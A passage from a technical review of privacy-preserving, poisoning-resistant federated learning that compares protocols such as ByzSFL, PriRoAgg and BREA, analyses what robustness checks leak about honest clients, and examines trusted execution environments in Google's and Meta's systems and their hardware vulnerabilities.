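Suppose the reference is (1, 0). A client with the update (3, 4) has a weight of 0.6. Rescaled to length 1, its update is (0.6, 0.8), so its weighted contribution is (0.36, 0.48). A client with the update (−3, 4) has a weight of 0. The server adds up the contributions and divides by the sum of the weights.

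A client has everything it needs to do this calculation itself. In *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), it does so and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the result is correct. The client encrypts its contribution and its weight with Paillier encryption, which allows others to add encrypted numbers but not to multiply them. One server checks the proofs and adds up the contributions. A second server holds the decryption key and decrypts only the totals.

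Fan and colleagues report 38 seconds per round for 19,000 parameters, compared with 3,224 seconds when a server calculates the weights under fully homomorphic encryption, which also allows multiplication. The proof is only 803 bytes, but the encrypted updates require a client to upload 9 megabytes for 19,000 parameters and 128 megabytes for 304,000. The larger upload is about 420 bytes per parameter, roughly a hundred times as much as in ACORN-detect.

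ByzSFL's proving times are surprisingly short. A client using Groth16 needed about one second for 9,000 parameters, whereas in the RoFL tests, Groth16 range proofs alone took about ten minutes for slightly fewer coordinates. ByzSFL's proof should take much more work than a range proof, because it is supposed to cover the encryption of every entry. Perhaps the tested version did not cover the encryption, in which case a client could prove the weight of a harmless update and then encrypt a poisoned one.

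Fan and colleagues say their software also supports Krum, trimmed means and medians. It is hard to see how a client could calculate these alone, since it doesn't have the other clients' updates.

### Shorter shares in PriRoAgg

PriRoAgg keeps BREA's single server but uses Lagrange coded computing to make the shares much shorter. A client cuts its update into K pieces and hides all of them on one curve, as Armadillo does with the numbers in a key. Each share is then 1/K as long as the update. In their experiments, Hou and colleagues set K + T to one less than the number of clients, so with 100 clients and T = 30, K is 69. An update's shares then total about 1.4 times its length, compared with 99 times in BREA. The client also has to share a proof.

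PriRoAgg uses robust rules that the server can finish from totals, rather than calculating distances between clients. Clients use a version of Prio's proofs to show that they calculated their part correctly.

One of these rules, robust learning rate, is a defence against backdoors. Each client shares its update and the sign of every entry in it. The server adds up the signs and reverses the total update for any parameter on which the clients disagree too much. With ten clients and a required margin of 4, if eight updates increase a parameter and two decrease it, the margin is 6 and the total update stands. If the split is six to four, the margin is 2 and the server reverses the total update. The formula in the paper compares 4 with the size of the larger group instead of the margin. This is presumably a slip, because the larger group always has at least five of the ten clients, so the formula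 would never reverse anything.

The other rule approximates the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Each client scales its update to length 1. The server adds the scaled updates and divides by the sum of the inverse lengths, 1/‖x‖. A very long update therefore has no more influence than a short one, but a very short one can stall training. If nine honest updates have length 1 and an attacker's has length 0.001, the server divides by 1,009 instead of about 10, and the model hardly changes. The server would have to cap the inverse lengths to prevent this.

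The short shares leave almost no room for error correction. With K = 69 and T = 30, the server needs 99 correct answers from 100 clients. By the formula from EIFFeL, it can tolerate one missing answer but no wrong ones, and two attackers who coordinate their wrong answers could change the total without the server noticing. Correcting wrong answers from 30 clients would limit K to 10, so each client would have to send ten times the length of its update. The server might be able to avoid this by checking the answers against the clients' public commitments, but Hou and colleagues rely on error correction. Their default timing test used ten clients and 1,000 parameters, so it is weak evidence of how PriRoAgg would perform with a large model.

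### Collusion and disclosure

All five designs assume that the servers follow the protocol. They differ in which parties must not collude and what the servers learn besides the new model.

| System | Collusion it assumes won't happen | What the servers also learn |
|---|---|---|
| BREA | Server with any client, or more than T clients | All pairwise distances and who was selected |
| He and colleagues | The two servers | All pairwise distances and the weights, but only server 2 |
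| ABBR | The two servers | Who was accepted and how much each update was shortened |
| ByzSFL | The two servers, or the decrypting server with a client | The sum of the weights and whose proofs failed |
| PriRoAgg | Server with more than T clients | The sum of the signs for each parameter, or the sum of the inverse lengths, and who cheated |

Two of the papers are inconsistent about collusion between servers and clients. He and colleagues say their protocol tolerates it, but later assume the servers have no incentive to collude. Fan and colleagues rule it out for the decrypting server, then argue that it wouldn't harm privacy. Such collusion could still harm the model, because the decrypting server also runs Groth16's trusted setup and could help a client forge a proof for any weight.

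### Medians over small groups

A compromise with less overhead is to run ordinary secure aggregation separately in small random groups and take the median of the group averages. The server sees these averages, so it can take the median without computing on hidden data. Suppose five groups report 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 50 for one parameter. The median is 0.2, so the attacker in the last group has almost no effect, but neither do the honest members of that group.

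The median is reliable only if most groups contain no attacker. If a share p of clients is malicious, a group of s clients contains no attacker with probability (1 − p)^s. This probability exceeds one half for groups of up to 13 clients when 5 per cent of clients are malicious, up to 6 when 10 per cent are, and up to 3 when 20 per cent are. The last column of the table assumes that exactly five clients out of 100 are malicious.

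| Group size | Groups per 100 clients | Chance that a group is clean, 5% malicious | Chance that at least half the groups contain an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 77% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 60% | 33% |
| 20 | 5 | 36% | 92% |

Smaller groups make the median harder to poison but give each client less privacy. In a group of five, a server that controls four clients can isolate the fifth client's update, so clients need some assurance that the server doesn't choose the groups.

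This method is the same as median-of-means, which did slightly better than a norm bound in *Hammer and Anvil*, but worse once the server also repaired the model. A norm bound also lets the server add up all clients' updates as a single group. On this evidence, small groups make sense mainly where it is too demanding for clients to prove that their updates are within a bound.

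## What the results of a robustness check reveal about honest clients

Secure multiparty computation hides everything except the agreed output, but that output can itself reveal private information. When three colleagues securely compute their average salary, any two of them can subtract their own salaries from the total to learn the third. Similarly, BREA's server learns the distances between updates, RoFL's server can learn their lengths, and most servers learn which clients failed a check, all of which plain secure aggregation would have hidden.

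### Distances between updates

Suppose an honest client's update is (x, y), and the server learns that its squared distances from (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 25, 20 and 18:

x² + y² = 25

(x − 1)² + y² = 20

x² + (y − 1)² = 18

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 2x − 1 = 5, so x is 3. Subtracting the third from the first leaves 2y − 1 = 7, so y is 4. For any hidden update u and known point p,

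‖u − p‖² = ‖u‖² − 2⟨p, u⟩ + ‖p‖²

Subtracting two such equations removes ‖u‖² and leaves a linear equation in the coordinates of u. Recovering an update with d coordinates therefore takes d + 1 suitably placed known points.

Clients who collude with the server can give it known points, because they know their own updates. In BREA, So and colleagues assume that no clients do this. If some did, the server would need a million and one colluders to recover a whole update with a million coordinates this way. Ten colluders would give it only nine linear equations and one length.

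But the colluders can choose which equations they get. If one sends an update of zeros and another sends a 1 in a single coordinate, the server learns that coordinate of every honest client's update. In a word predictor, a nonzero value in the block for a drug's name would show that the client had typed it.

A colluder can also read several coordinates at once by spacing them out, as ACORN does when it packs numbers. Suppose the honest update is (3, 4) again and the colluders send (0, 0) and (1, 100). Their squared distances from the honest update are 25 and 9,220. The formula gives ⟨p, u⟩ = (25 + 10,001 − 9,220)/2 = 403, which is 4 × 100 + 3, so the colluder can read off both coordinates.

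The size of BREA's prime limits how much this trick reveals. With the prime used in the test, each distance holds 32 bits, or two 16-bit coordinates, so ten colluders learn at most 20 of each honest client's million coordinates. A 76-digit prime would make the commitments safer, but each distance could then reveal about 15 coordinates.

Even without colluders, the server can see which clients have similar updates, and so perhaps which hospitals treat similar patients. It can also calculate how far each selected client is from the published average. Hou and colleagues warn that pairwise distances could help a curious server reconstruct updates, but they don't demonstrate an attack. The calculations above suggest that a few colluders could answer specific questions about a client but not recover its whole update.

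Revealing a separate distance for every coordinate is much more dangerous. Hou and colleagues point out that Trust-ZKFL, which compares updates this way, can expose a client's whole model if the client it is compared with colludes with the server.

Some newer designs still disclose distances. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) averages each gradient with its nearest neighbours before applying a robust rule. Its definition of privacy lets the server learn distances between the gradients and these averages, a leak that ABBR avoids.

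### Reported lengths

RoFL's server can set its norm bound from the median of the update lengths that clients report. Lycklama and colleagues say that revealing these lengths affects privacy "only marginally". That seems right if the server follows the protocol, because a length is a single number that many different updates share. But it does indicate how much a client's data changed the model, so a hospital with unusual patients might stand out.

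A malicious server could learn more by designing the model so that an update's length reveals whether the client's data have a chosen property, such as containing a particular photograph. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed how a server can craft a model in which certain parameters change only if the data have that property, and how it can stop the other parameters from changing. Combining the two would make the update's length almost zero unless the client's data had the property.

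The server would then get a separate answer to the question from each client that reported its length. It could send every client the same crafted model, so clients wouldn't notice anything by comparing the models they received. Pasquini and colleagues didn't use reported lengths in this way, but the attack follows from their techniques. It makes the leak more than marginal for RoFL, which claims to keep updates private from a malicious server.

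The server can find the median without seeing individual lengths. Lycklama and colleagues mention that cryptographic protocols can approximate it privately. One simple method is to divide the possible lengths into ranges and have each client enter a 1 for its own range and 0 for the others. Secure aggregation then gives the server only the totals. If 100 clients produce the totals 12, 31, 40 and 17, the median is in the third range. Clients would have to prove that they entered a single 1, which takes little computation for so few numbers. The server could then use a crafted model to learn how many clients had the property, but not which ones.

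### Verdicts

The result of a robustness check can reveal something about an honest client's data only if honest clients can fail. In RoFL, honest clients know the norm bound and clip their updates to it, so they always pass, and the result reveals nothing about their data.

If honest clients don't clip their updates, a rejection can reveal something about their data. In the intrusion-detection experiment, a tight bound caused the most rejections at the least typical sites, so a rejection was evidence that a site had unusual data.

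A server that can choose the bound could learn more. Suppose an update has a length of 5.3, and the server knows only that it is below 16. The update passes with a bound of 8, fails with 4, passes with 6 and fails with 5, so its length must be between 5 and 6. Ten more checks would narrow that range to about a thousandth. If the server has to wait for a new round before each check, the update changes between checks, so the server gets only a rough idea of how long the client's updates usually are.

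More flexible checks could expose more than an update's length. Some of EIFFeL's checks compare an update with a reference chosen by the server. A malicious server could test one coordinate by choosing a reference with a single nonzero entry, and with a suitable series of limits it could find a 16-bit value in 16 checks. Each check reveals at most one bit, so recovering a million such coordinates would take at least 16 million checks. But one check might be enough to reveal whether a client had used a certain word.

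Several safeguards would prevent this:

- The server publishes the check before clients compute their updates, and clients clip to the published bound.
- Each update goes through only one check.
- Clients refuse to take part if the bound is outside an agreed range or has changed too much. If it can fall by at most 10 per cent per round, the server needs seven rounds to halve it.
- If the check uses a reference update, the server publishes the data behind it so that clients can recompute it.

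EIFFeL already posts the check on a public bulletin board. Publishing it matters even when clients clip their updates, because a server could otherwise isolate one client's update by giving clients different bounds. Suppose the server gives 99 clients a bound of 0.001 and the target a bound of 10. The 99 clipped updates have a combined length of at most 0.099, so the sum of all 100 updates is nearly identical to the target's update. Clients can prevent this by checking that they all received the same bound.

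### Two sums that differ by one client

In the first three-client example, the total was 105. If the server excludes C and then obtains the total for A and B, which is 5, it can subtract to get C's value, 100. The same works with averages. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DIST-FL*, give the formula

W ≈ k · G₁ − (k − 1) · G₂

where W is the excluded client's update, G₁ is the average over all k clients and G₂ is the average without that client. Here the averages are 35 and 2.5, so W is 3 · 35 − 2 · 2.5 = 100.

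PriRoAgg can apparently expose a client's update to the server when that client fails the robustness check. Clients send their shares of the total and of the proof results in the same step. If some clients fail, the server asks the remaining clients to repeat the step without them. It can then reconstruct the totals with and without the failed clients, and if only one client failed, the difference reveals that client's update. This client will usually be malicious, but it could be an honest one with faulty software.

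EIFFeL avoids this by finishing the checks before clients add up any shares. Armadillo's committee also waits for the final list of clients. If the server might be malicious, the parties holding the shares must also refuse to respond to a second list in the same round.

Repeated calculations reveal even more with Krum. Ordinary Krum selects one client and outputs its update, so a single run exposes that client's update in full. Wu and colleagues describe how a server that could repeat the calculation would collect the other clients' updates. It would remove clients one at a time until the output changed, conclude that the last one removed was the selected client, and start again without that client.

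With 50 clients, this takes at most 1,225 removals, because the server needs at most 49 to find the first client, 48 to find the second, and so on. Wu and colleagues put the upper limit far too high, at (k − 1)! trials, which would be impossible for 50 clients. Removing a client that wasn't selected can change Krum's choice, so the server may sometimes attribute an update to the wrong client, but every output is still one client's full update.

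Sums over overlapping groups can also expose individual clients' values. If A and B add up to 5, A and C to 6, and B and C to 7, then A must be 2, B 3 and C 4. Systems that search for attackers by testing overlapping groups need to choose groups that don't allow this.

### What "aggregated privacy" permits

Hou and colleagues tried to define how much a robust aggregation rule may disclose. Under their definition, aggregated privacy, the server may learn only

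φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the updates and φ is a function chosen to suit the rule. If φ leaves the updates unchanged, this is ordinary secure aggregation. For the robust learning rate, φ returns the update and the sign of each entry, so the server learns how many clients want to increase each parameter but not which ones, unless they all agree.

BREA doesn't meet the definition because it reveals distances, each of which involves two particular clients. Hou and colleagues say that EIFFeL and RoFL also fail it because they reveal whether each update is valid. But PriRoAgg's server also learns whose proofs failed. Honest clients always pass in PriRoAgg, just as honest clients that clip always pass in RoFL, so the objection seems equally strong against both.

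More seriously, the definition doesn't limit φ. Suppose two clients hold 2 and 3, and φ returns a number and its square. The server learns that the numbers add up to 5 and their squares to 13. Only 2 and 3 fit, so the server has recovered both values, although it doesn't know which client holds which. With more clients, sums of higher powers would reveal the values in the same way. Aggregated privacy therefore rules out results about named clients, but whether the totals it permits are harmless depends on φ.

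### How much the sum itself reveals

The sum contains far more information than most of these results. The table shows what a server would learn in a round with 100 clients and a million parameters. "Calculation" means the leak follows from the mathematics, and "experiments" means researchers have carried out attacks.

| Result | Amount disclosed | Evidence of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the updates | 1,000,000 numbers | Experiments |
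| Second sum without one client | another 1,000,000 numbers | Calculation, and a procedure from Wu and colleagues |
| Pairwise distances | 4,950 numbers | Calculation |
| Lengths | 100 numbers | Calculation |
| Verdicts | 100 yes-or-no answers | Calculation |

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a server can tell which of two known updates a client sent, using only the sum from one round. The other clients' updates act as noise that hides any single coordinate fairly well, but each coordinate provides a little evidence, which adds up over the model's many coordinates.

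For n other clients and d parameters, they estimate that the two most distinguishable updates are at least

Δ = 2√(d / n)

standard deviations of this noise apart. If both kinds of error are equally likely, the server guesses wrong 31 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 0.6 per cent of the time when it is 5. For a model with a million parameters, it would take four million other clients to bring this minimum gap down to 1.

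In the experiments, 60 to 90 clients trained small models in each round. With a 210-parameter model trained on census data, both error rates could be as low as 0.5 per cent at the same time. They were even lower with a 7,850-parameter model trained on handwritten digits. Adding clients helped only slightly.

This was a deliberately severe test. The server simulated 25,000 updates from similar data to estimate the noise, and Ngo and colleagues searched thousands of possible updates for the pair that was easiest to tell apart. Telling which of two known updates was sent is also much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. Even so, the result contradicts the common assumption that a large group hides each member's update, and they recommend adding noise.

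A server can learn more by combining rounds. It usually picks different clients each time, which produces overlapping sums like those for A, B and C. The updates change between rounds, so the equations hold only approximately. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, reduce each sum to a few numbers that help detect a chosen property, then estimate each client's contribution to those numbers. This is more accurate than estimating every coordinate of every client's update, because fewer errors accumulate.

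The server only has to watch normal training, know who took part in each round, and have some data similar to the clients'. Kerkouche and colleagues used the method to infer whether a client had trained on a particular record, and to identify clients that were trying to ruin the model, for example by reversing their updates. So a server that can't identify a poisoner from the sum of one round may be able to do so over many rounds. They tested this for untargeted poisoning, not for backdoors.

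These attacks need the same clients to return repeatedly. Pasquini and colleagues note that most clients in large deployments probably take part only once, which makes the attacks impractical there. Hospitals that take part in every round are also safer, because if the group never changes, the server only gets sums over the same members. The risk is probably greatest for medium-sized groups whose members take turns.

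### When the server sends a crafted model

Secure aggregation assumes that clients choose their own inputs, but their updates depend on the model they receive. Pasquini and colleagues exploited this by sending the proper model to one target and a different model to everyone else. The second model's neurons never activate, so training doesn't change it and those clients send updates of zero. The sum is then the target's update. The attack works for any number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect. Pasquini and colleagues also reconstructed images from the isolated updates.

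Norm bounds don't help, because an update of zero satisfies any of them. Hou and colleagues argue that EIFFeL and RoFL therefore protect clients only from a semi-honest server, despite both systems' stronger claims. Those claims cover only the aggregation protocol, but a client needs protection throughout training.

Clients that compare hashes of their models can detect this attack, but not a harmful model that the server sends to everyone. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes such a model, which lets a server recover clients' inputs exactly from their gradients. The paper predicts that, with enough rounds, the attack could still recover the data from sums of gradients, though not necessarily whose data it was. The attack applies to clients that take a single gradient step, and the paper leaves extending it to several steps for future work.

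A server may also want the clients' data so that it can poison the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) studies a server that plants backdoors in question-answering systems without having any training data of its own. The server first extracts information about the clients' data from their gradients. When it received only summed gradients, it could still learn about the general distribution of the data.

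Clients can inspect a model before they train it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) presents a statistical test of the parameters that is meant to flag all known attacks of this type, including subtle ones, and disputes the view that a malicious server is an insurmountable threat. The test requires little enough computation to run on every model, though an attacker who knows it could try to design a model that passes.

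*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a protocol that releases the total for a parameter only if enough honest clients contributed a nonzero value to it. If everyone except the target sends zeros, the server gets nothing. But to count the contributions, the protocol reveals which entries of each client's update are nonzero. In a word predictor, that would again expose the words each client had typed.

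## Checking updates inside secure hardware

Krum and similar rules need access to every individual update, and running them on secret shares can take hours. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a computer in which a program can read the updates but, in principle, the computer's owner can't. The processor encrypts the area's memory and keeps out all other software, including the computer's main operating system. Intel's SGX isolates a single program in an area called an enclave. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

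### How a client checks the program

Before it sends anything, a client needs evidence that the server is running the promised program inside a TEE. It gets this through remote attestation. Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Analytics in Practice*, describe the steps in PAPAYA, Meta's system for collecting statistics from phones:

1. The operator publishes the program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
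2. The processor produces a signed attestation quote. This contains the hash of the program it has loaded, the hash of the program's settings, and the TEE's half of a Diffie–Hellman key exchange.
3. The client checks the signature and compares both hashes with the ones it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
4. The client completes the key exchange and encrypts its data with the resulting key, which only the program in the TEE shares.

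In federated learning, the program would then decrypt the updates, check them, add up the ones that pass and release only the total. The operator can't show clients a genuine quote and then decrypt their updates with a different program, because the quote ties the key to the program that produced it.

An attestation quote shows which program started, but someone still has to read the code to check that it is harmless. Srinivas and colleagues kept their code simple for this reason.

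### Robust rules at ordinary speed

Once the program in the TEE has decrypted the updates, it can run any rule that works on visible updates, including Krum, medians and FLAME, without redesign. One processor core can do Krum's calculations for 100 clients and a million parameters in a few seconds. *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated learning system for agriculture, uses TEEs to avoid the computing power that secure multiparty computation would need.

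Moving data into the TEE takes up most of the extra time. In preliminary measurements for *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), programs that mainly calculate slowed down much less than programs that mainly read data.

Memory can also be a constraint. *OLIVE* (Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2022) puts the usable memory of an SGX enclave at about 96 megabytes on most machines of the time, while 100 updates with a million 32-bit parameters each together take up 400 megabytes. Krum can work within this limit by processing the coordinates in blocks. A squared distance is a sum over coordinates, so the program can load the first 100,000 coordinates of every update, add their contribution to each distance, and then replace them with the next 100,000.

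SEAR, an academic system that runs robust aggregation in an SGX enclave, copes with the same limit by offering different ways to store the updates. *Voltran* (2024) criticises SEAR for depending on a single server, whose failure would stop the training.

### What memory accesses reveal

A TEE hides the contents of its memory, but the host can often find out which addresses the program uses. These addresses reveal information about a client's update when clients save bandwidth by sending only their largest entries. If a client sends only entries 3 and 7, the program adds them to the totals at addresses 3 and 7, and the host learns that those two parameters changed most.

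Kato and colleagues used this to infer what kinds of photographs clients had. Each client held photographs from two of 100 categories and sent the largest 1.25 per cent of the values in its update. A server that watched the addresses could identify the categories with about 90 per cent accuracy or better. It also needed the model from each round and some data similar to the clients'.

Full-length updates don't leak in this way, because the program goes through every address in order. But if the program reads only the updates selected by a robust rule such as Krum, the host can see which clients the rule rejected. The program can hide this by multiplying the selected updates by 1 and the rejected ones by 0, then adding them all.

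An algorithm is called oblivious if it accesses the same memory addresses in the same order regardless of the data. Kato and colleagues' oblivious method for adding up shortened updates takes a few seconds for a million parameters and is more than ten times as fast as a general-purpose method. Making a robust rule oblivious would make it slower than ordinary code, but probably still far faster than computing on secret shares.

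### How Google trains its keyboard models

Google already uses TEEs on a large scale. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system for computing statistics, which has summarised the topics of transcripts in Google's Recorder app. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now also uses TEEs to train production models for Gboard, the Android keyboard.

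Phones in the new Gboard system upload their encrypted training data instead of updates. This departs from the usual idea of federated learning, in which the data never leave the phone. In 2024 Google proposed a broader definition, based on whether clients keep control over how others use their data. The system works as follows:

1. Google publishes an access policy in a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. The policy contains the training program and the hashes of the software allowed to run it.
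2. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, issues an encryption key. The phone checks that the log contains both the service's software and the policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. A TEE on Google's servers asks for the decryption key. The key service refuses unless the TEE's software matches the policy.
5. The TEE trains the model, sharing the work with other TEEs after checking their attestations. It releases models with noise added, and the training data stay encrypted outside the TEEs.

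The key service also prevents Google from rerunning a round to get a second result with fresh noise. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can resume from the state it saved in any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

Phones no longer have to stay connected while they train, so many more can take part. With the old system, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point contributed to a Japanese model over 38 days. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months, and people typed just as fast with it. The models are still small, with at most 10 million parameters.

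### Which poisoning checks run in practice

Google could run Krum or a median in these TEEs, but its papers describe no rule that compares clients with one another. The system does limit each client's contribution, because differential privacy requires it. In an example from Eichner and colleagues, a query that counts purchases accepts at most three weekday purchases of any one kind from each phone, so a phone that reports 1,000 adds only 3 to the count.

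For model training, the corresponding limit is a bound on the norm of each update, which the TEE enforces by clipping. Because the TEE does the clipping, an attacker can't skip it, and clients don't need to prove in zero knowledge that their updates are within the bound. This bound has the same strengths and weaknesses as norm bounds enforced in other ways.

The Gboard system also limits poisoning because Google's TEEs compute the updates. An attacker can submit false training data but can't craft an update, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found crafted updates much more effective than false data. Daly and colleagues don't discuss this advantage.

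An attacker's phone also gets fewer chances to take part. The old system was more likely to pick phones that were available often, so an attacker could leave a phone plugged in and connected to Wi-Fi to raise its chances of being picked. Over 5,000 rounds of training the English model, one phone could take part up to eight times in the old system and up to three times in the new one.

However, these limits apply to each upload, and Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't prevent fake clients from submitting data. Differential privacy still protects honest clients' data, but the fake clients' combined influence on the result grows with their number. In the design by Eichner and colleagues, the phone's own software enforces the rule against contributing too often, so a tampered phone might be able to upload many times unless Google blocks it by other means.

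Clients also can't verify how strict the contribution limits are. Cheu and colleagues leave the limits out of the access policy because the privacy guarantee holds for any limit, as long as the noise is scaled to it. This is reasonable for a company that wants its own results to be accurate, but a group of hospitals that don't fully trust the server's operator should put the limits in the policy.

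Meta's PAPAYA system for training models can't inspect clients' updates. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes how each client sends a masked update to an ordinary server and only the mask's 16-byte seed to an SGX enclave. When enough updates have arrived, the enclave regenerates the masks and releases their total, which the server subtracts from the sum of the masked updates. The enclave does the same job as the second server in TAPAS. Because the enclave never receives an update, the clients would have to prove that their hidden updates are valid.

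Huba and colleagues chose this design because they estimated that moving 100 updates of 20 megabytes each into the enclave would take nearly 650 milliseconds. That doesn't seem too slow, since one of their training runs took about 18 hours to process a million updates. Moving a million 20-megabyte updates at the estimated rate would take about 1.8 hours, and some of that could overlap with other work.

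The PAPAYA system for statistics decrypts individual reports inside the enclave, and Srinivas and colleagues tested it on nearly 100 million Android phones. But they deliberately limited the enclave to adding up reports, removing rare values and adding noise, and they describe no poisoning check. In September 2026 Daly and colleagues still listed PAPAYA among the systems that aggregate updates with SGX, but that doesn't show how widely Meta uses it now.

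### Putting the hardware in the client

A TEE in the client's device can instead attest that the client trained the model as instructed. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system that does this on Raspberry Pi computers.

A recorder in the TEE logs the training program's steps and the changes to important values, such as the model's weights. The program can't alter its settings or training data after loading them. At the end of the round, the TEE signs the log together with the update and a new random number from the server, so the client can't reuse an old report. The server rejects the update if the log shows anything unexpected, such as a change to the weights that didn't come from a training step. It should therefore reject an update that the client multiplied by 100 after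 training.

Training data that are false before the program loads them still pass these checks. If an attacker has already labeled pictures of green cars as birds, every later step is correct and the log looks normal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues say that Sentinel mitigates data poisoning, but this seems to hold only for data that someone changes after loading. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly defend against attacks on a device's sensors or inputs.

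Sentinel's server sees each update, so clients would also need secure aggregation. The attested program could clip and mask the update, so clients wouldn't need a zero-knowledge proof that it is small. Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues describe it, is a step towards this. Its clients train in SGX enclaves, and a TEE on the server checks which code they ran before their updates are accepted.

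This approach is harder to use on phones. Eichner and colleagues note that suitable TEEs aren't widely available on client devices. An attacker who owns a device can also take it apart, whereas tampering with a server's hardware requires access to the building it's in.

### Attacks on the hardware

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, message length or memory access, that reveals something about a secret computation. Eichner and colleagues give the example of AMD's memory encryption, which always produces the same encrypted text for the same value at the same address, so the host can see whether a value has changed. In 2025 Cheu and colleagues wrote that Google's system did not yet protect against side channels. SNPeek, a 2026 project, analyses these leaks in confidential virtual machines.

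Physical attacks can do more damage. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's memory and its processor. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the device costs less than $1,000 to build and can extract secret keys from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, even with a newer AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the host. Two slightly earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail works on DDR5, which the latest TEEs use, and also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors.

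An attacker who extracts an attestation key can sign a false quote that makes an ordinary computer running the attacker's program look like a TEE running the approved one. Clients would then send their updates to that computer, and the attacker could read every update and return any result.

Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail. They say these products aren't designed to withstand attacks that require physical access, so customers shouldn't expect a fix for the chips they already have.

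Eichner and colleagues also left physical attacks out of scope for Google's design, because such attacks required great sophistication and had no known remedy. The low price of the TEE.fail device weakens the argument about sophistication, although an attacker still needs physical access to the server. The company that runs the data centre can get that access easily. TEEs therefore protect phone owners much better against hackers and employees with remote access than against an operator determined to read their data.

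Flaws in the processor can also let software interfere with a TEE. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In February 2025 Google disclosed a flaw in AMD processors that let an attacker load malicious microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates. Google's access policies set minimum version numbers for AMD's security components, so the key service can refuse machines that lack a fix.

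All of this also depends on the chip maker, whose keys make the quotes trustworthy. A dishonest manufacturer could certify a fake TEE, and Cheu and colleagues assume that the manufacturer and the operator don't collude. Eichner and colleagues argue that clients' data are safe as long as either the hardware or the rest of the platform remains uncompromised. This helps against outsiders, but not when the operator exploits a hardware flaw.

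| Failure | Can it expose updates? | Can it falsify the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Side channel that reveals memory accesses or timing | Yes, usually in part | Not by itself |
| Stolen attestation key | Yes | Yes |
| Software attack that changes the TEE's memory | Possibly, by making the program release too much | Yes |
| Malicious microcode | Yes | Yes |
| Chip maker certifies a fake TEE | Yes | Yes |
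| Fake clients or false training data | Not if the noise is sufficient | Yes, within the contribution limits |

A company that trains its own model has little reason to falsify the result, so the exposure of private data is usually the greater concern. In a group of hospitals, the member that hosts the server could falsify the result and expose private data. In Google's keyboard system, a failure would expose what people typed rather than updates computed from it.

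### Adding encryption inside the TEE

Google has started to combine TEEs with secure aggregation so that individual data stays private even if the hardware's protection fails. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect researchers to keep finding new side channels. In their system for computing statistics, each phone encrypts its contribution and sends it in a single message. The TEE adds up the encrypted contributions without decrypting any of them, and small committees of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the total. Attestation shows clients that the TEE is running the right program. Google plans to use the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work.

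This protects clients better than a TEE alone, but the program can no longer filter or clip individual contributions, so clients would again have to prove that their hidden values are within bounds.

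## Differential privacy and poisoning defences in the same system

The total can itself expose a client, so Ngo and colleagues recommended adding noise to it. Differential privacy can be used to calculate how much noise is enough. It also limits each client's influence on the model, so it should help against poisoning too, but in practice the noise can weaken other defences.

### What the guarantee says

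Let D be the data of all clients, and let D′ be the same data with one client added or removed. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[outcome in S, given D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[outcome in S, given D′] + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an outcome that has a 10 per cent chance without a client's data has at most a 27 per cent chance with it. A smaller ε gives more privacy. δ allows for rare exceptions and is usually tiny, such as one in 100,000.

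A sum of updates can be made differentially private by clipping each update to a maximum length C, so that no client can change the sum by more than C, and then adding normally distributed noise to each coordinate, with a standard deviation proportional to C. Every round releases another noisy total, so ε grows during training. The simplest way to calculate the overall ε is to add up the values for each round, though more careful accounting gives a lower figure.

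Some systems protect single training examples instead of whole clients. At the same ε, this guarantee is much weaker, because a client with 500 examples counts as 500 separate contributors. It therefore puts almost no limit on what a malicious client can do.

### Who adds the noise

Under central differential privacy, the server adds noise to the sum. Under local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own data before sending its update. Under distributed differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the total to the server.

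The table gives the standard deviation of the noise per coordinate for 1,000 clients and a clipping limit of 1. The noise in all three rows protects a client about equally well.

| Placement | Added by each client | In the total | Whom clients must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 0 | 1 | The server, or its secure hardware |
| Local | 1 | 32 | Nobody |
| Distributed | 0.032 | 1 | The secure aggregation protocol and enough other clients |

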